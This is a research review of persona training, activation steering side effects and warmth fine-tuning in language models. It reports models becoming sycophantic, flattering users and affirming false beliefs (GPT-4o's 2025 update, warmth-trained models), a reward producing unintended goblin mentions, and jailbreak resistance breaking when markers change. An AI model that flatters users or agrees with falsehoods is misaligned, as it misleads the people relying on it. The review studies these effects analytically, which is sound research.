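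Maiya and colleagues measured the trained personas without asking the models to describe themselves. They told each model to pick one of two traits and show it in a reply without naming it, and a judge guessed which trait it had picked. Thousands of these guesses gave a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between different models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training towards the same persona, so the method gave different models much the same character. The resistance to breaking character that Lambert reports comes from this study, which also found that trained personas held up better than steered ones. Scores on common benchmarks changed little, although *Side Effects of Character Training* finds that models trained this way usually acquire the intended values along with some unintended changes.

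### Putting the persona into pretraining

Character training starts from a model that can already imitate many characters. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead put the desired character into the pretraining text. They had a language model comment in the first person on about 10% of the documents, as someone with a written set of values would. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. Each followed a marker that also opens the assistant's turn in later chat training.

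The training used the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the documents and comments, so it ties the persona to a marker in the text. An auxiliary representation loss would instead tie the persona to a place in the hidden states.

The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, models trained with comments from the start preferred the misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than those trained with them only near the end. In a smaller model trained on less text, the gap was about 4 points. Late comments worked as well or better against jailbreaks, so early training mattered for values but not for refusals. These figures come from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse in free-form answers.

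The persona carried over to the dilemmas only if the later chat training used replies written in the same manner, a step that Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*. The marker itself seems to matter less than they first thought. In an early test on the smaller model, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that using a different marker in chat training removed all the added resistance to jailbreaks, but in the full study matching the marker had only a small effect. Anyone running public weights can also change the marker after training. Doing so broke resistance to jailbreaks in every model, including the ordinary ones, but barely changed the models' values.

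Further training weakened the persona without erasing it. After 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models followed the values less well, but those with early comments still followed them better than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept it near 2%. Nobody yet knows whether the binding survives reinforcement learning, which companies now use at very large scale.

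### Two personas that went wrong

OpenAI has published accounts of two persona failures in its deployed models. Both accounts concern rewards and prompts rather than losses on hidden states.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic: the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy.

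OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and then spent about a day restoring the previous version of the model for everyone. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled them.

The other failure began with a personality setting called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked ChatGPT to be playful, and a reward in training encouraged the style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward also tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as the rest.

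The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as the habit grew under that prompt during training, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit by reusing some of the model's own answers. GPT-5.5 also had the habit, although it never offered the Nerdy setting. A style trained under a persona flag could spread in the same way, so developers would need to track the style with the flag off as well as on.

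OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. The instruction is in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

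## How control of one attribute changes other behaviour

OpenAI rewarded a playful style in ChatGPT and got goblins as well. The goblins were a *side effect*, a change in behaviour other than the one that a developer meant to control. Measuring a side effect takes two runs on the same prompts:

side effect on B = average score for B with the control − average score for B without it

B can be any behaviour that the developer did not set out to change. Suppose a developer turns on a formality flag, and the share of replies that correct a user's mistake falls from 80% to 70%. The side effect on correcting mistakes is −10 percentage points. A drop in slang is not a side effect, because using less slang is part of formality. Developers should list the changes they intend before they measure anything, since almost any result can look intended afterwards.

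Concept leakage concerns what a concept's activation encodes, whereas a side effect concerns what the model does. Leakage can occur even in a model that nobody steers. Steering with a "concise" concept that has no leakage could still make answers less helpful, because short answers leave things out.

Steering strong enough to make the text incoherent causes general damage: scores for accuracy, courtesy and almost everything else drop together, so we can't infer from those drops how the attribute relates to these other qualities. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding several personality vectors made perplexity rise sharply before the personality had shifted much. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) treated incoherent text as a failure of the method and analysed only set-ups whose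 text scored at least 4 out of 5 for fluency.

### Four causes of side effects

Attributes that occur together in the training text can become linked in the model. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model along a "nervous" vector and also measured carelessness, whose vector had a 0.60 correlation with the nervous one. Carelessness rose about 18% as much as nervousness, probably because nervous people in stories and forum posts are often careless too, though the experiment did not trace the link to the data. The paper takes 18% as a sign that steering is well targeted. That is fair for one vector, but if the effects add up, a persona built from five such vectors could make the model almost as careless as steering directly for carelessness.

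Later layers can also use one signal for several purposes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, then computed a vector for each emotion from the model's hidden states on those stories. The vectors raise the logits of related words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". They also affect which activities the model chooses. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the hidden states for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added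 and 15% with "hostile" added. A developer who only wanted happier wording could therefore change the model's preferences too. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also influence sycophancy.

A third cause is lost capacity. Reserving part of the hidden state leaves less room for everything else, which may partly explain why perplexity rose as Ye and Cui reserved more dimensions. Less room can also link attributes that used to be separate. Suppose a model stores three attributes at right angles in three dimensions, so that steering one does not change the other two. If training reserves one dimension for politeness, the three attributes have to share the remaining two, where the most even arrangement puts them 120° apart. Each pair then has a cosine of −0.5, so raising one attribute by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. The effect should be much weaker with thousands of dimensions,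 but Ye and Cui did not test for it.

Finally, a developer can choose settings that did not occur in training. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) splits a steering vector into a part inside the subspace that the model's hidden states normally occupy, which the researchers estimated from 500 prompts, and a part outside it. They try to minimise the outside part because it may make the text incoherent. A similar problem arises when a developer subtracts a concept more strongly than it is present, which amounts to a negative activation. In Steerling-8B, subtracting a publishing concept promoted programming terms.

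### Why concise answers seem less expert

Setting a style can have side effects even when a developer does it with a single word in a prompt. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and identified 12 styles that often appear in the papers' prompts, such as friendly, concise and expert. They then asked three models to reply to the opening messages of real and everyday conversations, either with an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response" or with no style instruction. For each of the 12 styles, a judge model picked the reply that showed it more strongly. A win rate of 50% for the replies with an instruction means that the instruction made no difference to that style.

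Replies from models told to be concise won 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Some effects were asymmetric. Telling models to be expert made their replies seem more efficient (a 66.0% win rate), but telling them to be efficient made their replies seem less expert (a win rate below 40%).

Cho and colleagues tried two fixes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One added "and expert" to the concise prompt, and the other left the prompt unchanged but steered the model towards expertise.

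| Control | Win rate for concise | Win rate for expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt for concise | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Prompt for concise and expert | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Prompt for concise, steer for expert | 36.7% | 66.0% |

Both repairs restored the expertise but lost the conciseness. Some pairs of styles don't conflict in this way. For example, adding "efficient" to an instruction to be polite raised Qwen3-8B's win rate in politeness comparisons from 69.7% to 98.3%.

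In these results, Qwen3-8B judged how expert the replies seemed, and it may mistake length for expertise. Nobody checked whether the concise replies contained more mistakes. The replies were also single short messages, not long conversations with real users. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model on concise replies should check whether the training has removed useful explanation. Adding "expert" to the prompt may not restore that explanation without also restoring the length.

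### Measuring 67 behaviours against one another

Cho and colleagues measured 12 styles. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours, ranging from humour and empathy to careful coding and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a *cross-effect matrix* for each model, a table with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they scored. Each entry comes from the same procedure:

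1. Compute a steering direction as the mean difference between hidden states on about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it.
2. Find the widest range of steering strengths, in both directions, that leaves the text intact. Perplexity may rise by at most 20%, and the text must not become too repetitive.
3. Generate four replies at each of five strengths in that range, for each of 96 prompts. The prompts cover six kinds of situation, including ambiguous requests, coding, upset customers and borderline harmful requests.
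4. Have a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, then average the slopes over the prompts.

Suppose the steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 per unit of strength and the strengths span 4 units, so the total change is 0.4. At either end, the score differs from the unsteered model's by 0.2. The published figures cover the full range, so they are larger than the change from the unsteered model.

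Each matrix required about 128,000 replies. Steering reliably changed the behaviour it targeted for 52 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, so only those count as sources of side effects. Steering them could still affect the other behaviours.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant link, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range, but some were far larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the links, because steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

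One pattern, elaboration versus terseness, explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Each steered behaviour has a number for how much it makes the model elaborate, and each scored behaviour has a number for how much it responds to elaboration. The predicted effect is the product of the two. For example, if steering for initiative has a value of 2 and giving examples has a value of 0.3, the predicted rise in examples is 0.6.

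This fits the result for concise replies, and the judge's preference for longer replies doesn't fully explain it. Length alone explained 11% to 19% of the variation, and the pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for reply length. A developer who installs several tones could find that many of them also change how much the model elaborates.

This pattern does not explain the other 36% of the variance. For about half of the significant links, most of the effect came from something else. In the Gemma models, much of the effect on safety behaviours did too. Keeping replies the same length would therefore not prevent a style control from changing refusals.

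### Why similarity is a poor guide

Two attributes can affect each other in opposite ways when steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Developers often use the cosine between steering directions to predict which other behaviours will change, but the cosine is the same whichever attribute is steered, so it can't predict this difference.

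A symmetric measure cannot predict both effects when steering attribute A changes B differently from how steering B changes A. The cosine between A and B, for example, gives the same prediction for both effects. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, any nonzero prediction gets one sign wrong, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which misses both effects.

Ong and colleagues tested how well similarity predicted the effects of behaviours left out of the fit. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance. The best of several variants, which corrects for the directions in which hidden states already vary most, explained 23%. Opposite signs can't be the only reason these figures are low, because in most pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had the same sign. Cosine similarity also doesn't reflect how easily a behaviour changes, which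 differs widely between behaviours. Which behaviour was scored accounted, on its own, for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of effects.

In all three models, the cosine between a new steering direction and the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. This makes the cosine an unreliable safety check, although some developers treat a low value as reassuring.

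The similarity between two directions also depends on the layer. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the directions for the same two tones can be similar at one layer and opposing at another, so moving the intervention to a different layer changes the interference without removing it.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found one-way effects in larger models too. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they removed small subspaces linked to sycophancy and to different reasons for refusing, such as copyright or deception. Overlap between two subspaces showed which behaviours could affect each other, but it did not reliably predict how strongly. Effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace lay close to the directions that carry the model's final decision, for example to refuse or comply. Each subspace has its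 own degree of closeness to those directions, which may be why removing the subspace for one behaviour can change a second behaviour a great deal, while removing the second's barely changes the first.

### Forecasting which way a behaviour will move

Ong and colleagues get around the symmetry by describing each behaviour in two ways. A steering direction describes how to push the model towards it, and a probe describes how to recognise it in hidden states. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies from each model and trained a probe for each behaviour, four or five layers after the steering layer. On the same replies, they fitted a linear map W that predicts the later hidden state from the one at the steering layer. The forecast is

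predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction for i, and rⱼ is the probe for j. Wvᵢ estimates what the push has become by the time it reaches the later layer, and multiplying by the probe gives the expected change in j.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and W leaves them unchanged. Thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5). Uncertainty disclosure has the steering direction (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering for thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) = 0.5. Steering for uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by (0 × 1) + (1 × −0.5) = −0.5. The cosine between the two steering directions is 0, so someone who checked only their similarity would have expected no effect either way.

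The researchers flagged the tenth of effects that the forecast predicted to be largest. The forecast got the direction of these effects right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. However, plain cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on the effects it flagged itself, and its difference from the forecast was within the margin of error in every model. This may be because pairs with opposite signs tend to have slightly smaller effects than other pairs, so few of them may have been flagged.

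The forecast's advantage is clearer when it is used to rank all the side effects of a newly steered behaviour. The table gives the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects, for behaviours that the probes could read reliably. The last row gives the estimated maximum correlation possible given the noise in the measurements.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
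| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

Copying works better but needs an existing matrix. The forecast also needs some existing measurements, because the researchers tuned W using the measured effects of other behaviours. With a fixed setting, the forecast's correlation fell to 0.269 and 0.326 in the two Gemma models. It also flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. A developer can use it to choose which behaviours to test first, but testing only those will miss most of the largest effects.

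All these results depend on language-model judges. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with the first. But when one of the researchers rated samples without seeing the judge's scores, only 4 of 15 behaviours reached the level of agreement the researchers had set in advance.

### Which behaviours change most

Ordinary benchmarks can miss side effects because they test the abilities that change least. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, invent fewer facts or show less bias, using five methods. They measured what they call *entanglement*, the typical size of the changes in everything else:

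entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

If three other scores change by 2, −10 and 1 points, the entanglement is √((4 + 100 + 1)/3), about 5.9 points. Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out.

The first version of the benchmark, *SteeringControl*, measured ten secondary behaviours, which were not direct targets of steering. Four were social: sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human-like traits, and prolonging conversations needlessly. The others were expert reasoning, commonsense reasoning, belief in common misconceptions, subtly changing a user's opinion when rewording it, moral judgment, and political views.

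Social behaviours and moral or political judgment changed most. Their average entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models, while that of reasoning stayed below 2% in all three. The largest fall in a social behaviour was 76%. Suppressing refusal consistently made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Steering models away from inventing facts shifted their political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

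Some of the gap between social behaviour and reasoning may be noise. The first version had only 110 prompts for each social behaviour and about 450 to 500 for each reasoning test. Random changes in small samples increase entanglement because the changes are squared and so can't cancel out. But noise can't explain a 76% fall. For a developer who controls tone, a stable reasoning score is almost no evidence that the model still disagrees with users when it should.

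Two precautions reduced the side effects. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried *conditional steering*, which intervenes only when the prompt's hidden state resembles those of prompts that need it. For refusal, this worked about as well as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions, so the steering switched on at the wrong times. Conditional steering would probably have the same difficulty with tone, since developers usually want a tone to appear in ordinary replies.

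### From steering to attributes installed by a loss

Neither Siu et al. nor Ong et al. tested an auxiliary representation loss, and the first version of the benchmark lists weight-changing methods as future work. How far their results apply to such a loss depends on where in the model's representations the loss encodes the attribute.

If an auxiliary loss trains the model along a direction that later layers already use, as Ackerman did with honesty, the side effects of steering along that direction should be a reasonable first guide to those of training along it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards joy and prompting it to be joyful both made it easier to jailbreak. Since two such different methods had the same side effect, the link between joy and compliance probably lies in what the model has learned. But other side effects varied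 with the method. For example, fine-tuning towards neuroticism weakened resistance to jailbreaks, while steering towards agreeableness increased agreement with stereotypes.

Newly reserved dimensions offer no such preview, and their side effects should depend mostly on the training text. If the polite replies in that text also give in to the user more often, later layers can lower the token loss by using the politeness flag to predict both behaviours. Developers have more control over this than over the side effects of steering, because they can add polite replies that don't give in and blunt ones that do. Once the flag has made the opening of a reply polite, the model may still give in more often because of associations it learned in pretraining.

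Keeping each attribute in its own dimensions doesn't guarantee independence, and it could also weaken control. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced all its trait directions to be at right angles to one another, steering became much weaker. It therefore separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, arguing that some traits share structure the model needs for coherent text. A loss might avoid this problem because, unlike steering, it can train the model to use separate dimensions from the start.

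Training a model with a flag both on and off has the advantage that neither setting is new when the model is used. This advantage disappears if the developer sets the flag higher than in training or combines flags that never occurred together in training.

Training with an auxiliary loss changes the model's weights, so unlike ordinary steering, it can also have side effects that remain when the control is off. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of users' false claims before training, 15% afterwards with the politeness flag off, and 25% with it on. The flag accounts for 10 points of the increase and the training for 5. Comparing the trained model with the flag on and off would miss the 5 points from training, and turning the flag off would not remove them. Grant and colleagues' models showed a side effect of this kind when they partly failed to learn the capital letters, since the failure persisted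 after the steering vector was removed.

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method could in principle predict the changes in other behaviour that are due to the switch. The change in the flag would replace the steering direction, and the probes and the map would come from the trained model's ordinary replies. The method would need adapting for a design like Ye and Cui's, which overwrites the flag at every layer rather than steering once. It would not predict changes caused by the training itself.

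A direct test would train one tone into a model with an auxiliary loss, then produce the same tone in the original model by steering and by prompting, adjusting the strengths until independent judges rate the tone equally strong in all three versions. Scoring these versions on the 67 behaviours, along with the unmodified original model and the trained model with its flag off, would separate the effects of the tone, the flag and the training. The replies would also need checking for factual accuracy, because a judge that scores how careful or expert a reply seems can miss a confidently stated error.

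## Warmth training and its effect on accuracy

Warmth is a good test of whether developers can change a model's tone without changing the substance of its answers, because researchers have counted the factual errors that come with added warmth. The studies below made models warmer by ordinary fine-tuning on warm text or by prompting, not with an auxiliary representation loss, so they offer only indirect evidence about what a warmth flag would do.

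### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies. They sampled evenly across kinds of request and included refusals. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the voice of the user's closest friend and to keep every fact. They also told it to reassure the user and validate the user's feelings, according to the instructions printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

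The researchers fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a small language model to measure how much more probable each reply was after phrases like "My friend said" than after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the fine-tuned models' replies to be warmer.

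The tests had 500 questions each on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), plus 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents in support.

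### How large the effect is

The paper's abstract gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise on ordinary questions was 7.43 points. The rise on these questions ranged from 4.9 points on TriviaQA to 8.6 on MedQA. The average is still large compared with the models' original error rates of 4% to 35%, and amounts to a relative increase of about 60%.

The larger figures come mostly from particular models and from questions to which Ibrahim and colleagues added a remark such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", a wrong belief such as "I think the answer is London", or both. The table gives each warm model's extra errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four tests.

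| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a wrong belief | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The study covered 90 such combinations of model and added text, including anger, closeness and high stakes. Only about a third reached 10 points, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen. None reached 30, so the 30-point figure presumably comes from a single test. The headline range describes the bad cases, and 7 points better represents the typical case.

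Expressions of sadness had the largest effect of any added remark. In the paper's regression, they widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points. The gap more than doubled in Qwen and both Llama models but shrank in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

The paper also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a user's false belief. When users stated a wrong belief, the original models gave a wrong answer about 24% of the time, and warmth training raised that rate by 11 percentage points.

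Warmth training made the models more sycophantic on average, but most of those 11 points probably reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than agreement with the user. In the same analysis, warm models made 7.6 points more errors when the user stated no belief, so only the remaining 3.4 points depended on what the user believed. Some test questions, such as the one about Hitler, hint at a falsehood themselves, but the medical questions generally don't, and errors rose most on those.

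### Whether warmth was the cause

Fine-tuning can harm a model whatever the tone of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. Scores on two tests of general ability, MMLU and the maths problems of GSM8K, stayed about the same, except that Llama-8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

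Cold fine-tuning was the most informative control. Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o were fine-tuned on the same conversations, but with replies in a concise, direct and unemotional style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced false facts, the cold replies would probably have kept many of them, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' drop in accuracy.

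However, a cold style isn't neutral, because training a model to get to the point may improve its accuracy, which would make warmth look worse by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't run the cold-style control on Llama-8B or Mistral-Small.

Prompting models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training them to be. A system prompt with similar instructions raised Llama-70B's accuracy on ordinary questions by 4.4 points and lowered Qwen's by 4.1. When users stated a wrong belief, Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points.

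Refusals are a smaller complication, because the researchers left them out of the accuracy scores on every test except the disinformation one. The original Llama models refused about 5% of the medical questions and the warm versions less than 1%, so some of the extra medical errors may come from questions that only the warm models tried to answer.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a neutral control. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. Average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. They conclude that the root cause of the decline is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

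That seems right for their models, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. They used about ten times as many conversations, and their original replies came from early versions of ChatGPT, which may have lowered newer models' performance to that of early ChatGPT. In the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, cold training on the same source did little or no harm.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter for honesty. They built a smaller dataset that more closely resembled the tests and had GPT-4o answer every prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone chosen for the task: direct for maths, professional for medicine, firm where the user might be seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. On 125 questions from MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true, the three models trained on warm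 replies scored 7, 15 and 29 points lower for honesty than their counterparts trained on the chosen tones. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the warm models did at least as well as their counterparts. Training on warm replies can apparently make a model less likely to stand by an answer without reducing its knowledge.

### Refusing harmful requests

Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of safety. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, every warm model's refusal rate was within 2 percentage points of its original model's.

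Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training weakens safety, and that different training data can reduce the harm. They took conversations from the same source and used the same instructions for warm rewriting. For their alternative training data, GPT-4o first rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, then wrote warm, calming replies. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse 300 harmful requests.

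| Fine-tuning data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Warm replies | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Blunt users, original replies | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

Warm replies made two models less safe and two safer, so support for the general claim is weak. Even the rise for Qwen is uncertain, because the same model without fine-tuning scored 40% in this experiment and 51% in another. On 265 further prompts, most of which used tricks such as persuasion, warm replies increased harmful answers in only one of the four models.

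Stronger evidence comes from EmpatheticDialogues, a set of emotional conversations between people. Fine-tuning on it raised the failure rate by 22 to 35 points in three of the four models. But this dataset differs from the others in much more than warmth.

The two studies could disagree on safety for several reasons. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times as high and trained for up to five passes through the data instead of two. They also used smaller models. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' models refused nearly everything on AdvBench before training, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a slight weakening. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a reply complied, while Cheung and Yang searched for about 30 refusal phrases, so a warm reply that opens with "I'm sorry" and then gives harmful instructions could count as a refusal. The heavier training is perhaps the most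 likely reason, since it would also explain why the rates moved so far in both directions, but neither study varied these factors one at a time.

The alternative data did better than plain warm replies in seven of eight comparisons across the two sets of prompts, and it still made the models warmer. So training a model to be warmer doesn't have to make it more compliant. It is less clear whether the blunt users caused the improvement. The instructions GPT-4o received for the calming replies also included refusing harmful requests and avoiding sycophantic agreement, but the plain warm instructions did not include either. Cheung and Yang also didn't train a model on the original users with the original replies, so there is nothing to compare the third row of the table with.

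### Why warmth might bring agreement

There are three main explanations, and more than one may be true.

People often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, so warm passages in pretraining text may also tend to be agreeable. Training for warmth would then draw on an association the model already has. Qwen's results fit this explanation, since prompting it to be warm reduced its accuracy without any fine-tuning, and reduced it more when the user was wrong. But Llama-70B showed little of this effect.

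Pushing a model toward accuracy also seems to make it less warm. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations, separately for sycophancy and for acknowledging the user's feelings appropriately. When told to put accuracy first, the models tended to become cold and dismissive.

Alternatively, the fine-tuning data may have taught both. GPT-4o kept the facts but added validation to replies of every kind. If few of the users were wrong about anything, the models saw few examples of a warm reply that corrected the user. Cheung and Yang's results support this explanation, at least for harmful requests, because a different set of warm replies had a different effect.

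The model may also represent warmth and agreement together, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. *The Geometry of Yes*, a forum post about the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, reports that the vectors for "loving", "happy" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

But some forms of sycophancy are clearly separable. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed directions in Qwen3-30B for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. The two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07), and praise stayed separate from both throughout. Steering along one direction mostly changed only the corresponding behaviour. However, the researchers studied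 praise rather than warmth and derived the directions from simple claims such as "18 − 12 = 5", so warmth and agreement could still overlap in an emotional conversation.

Cheung and Yang measured the cosine similarity between a warmth direction and a direction for complying with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it was below 0.08 in three of the four models. Plain warm training lowered it in all four, including the two that became less safe. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to side effects, but these results provide no evidence that warmth training works by making the two directions more similar.

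### What separate labels would do

If a developer trains one flag for warmth and another for agreeing with a false claim, the labels have to distinguish between the two. For example, if a user has just been humiliated for believing the earth is flat, a reply that sympathises but still explains that the earth is round should count as warm but not as agreeing.

Separate labels aren't enough if the two always coincide in the training text. Suppose a later layer computes

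agreement = a × warmth flag + b × agreement flag

and every training reply has both flags at 1 or both at 0, with agreement to match. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit the text. If both start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, to 0.5 each, and turning on warmth alone then produces half the agreement. Adding warm replies that disagree forces a to 0 and b to 1. A concept layer like Steerling-8B's has the same need for such examples, because its losses don't separate the known concepts from one another.

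The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when the developer turns on the warmth flag and leaves the agreement flag off.

| Explanation | Warm replies in the training text rarely disagree | Warm replies disagree as often as cold ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fine-tuning data taught both | Agreement rises | Agreement doesn't rise |
| They occur together in human text | Agreement rises | Agreement rises mainly in situations unlike the training text |
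| The model represents them together | Agreement rises | Agreement rises even in familiar situations, although both flags have the right values |

If the fine-tuning data cause the problem, balanced text should fix it even without a representation loss, and the flags would only add a way to switch the behavior on or off. If the association comes from pretraining, the balanced examples should override it in situations like the ones they cover, but a warm opening could still lead to agreement elsewhere, such as in a long conversation with a distressed user. If warmth and agreement share a representation, later layers may keep using the old direction alongside the new flags. Removing that direction should then reduce agreement, but also some of the warmth.

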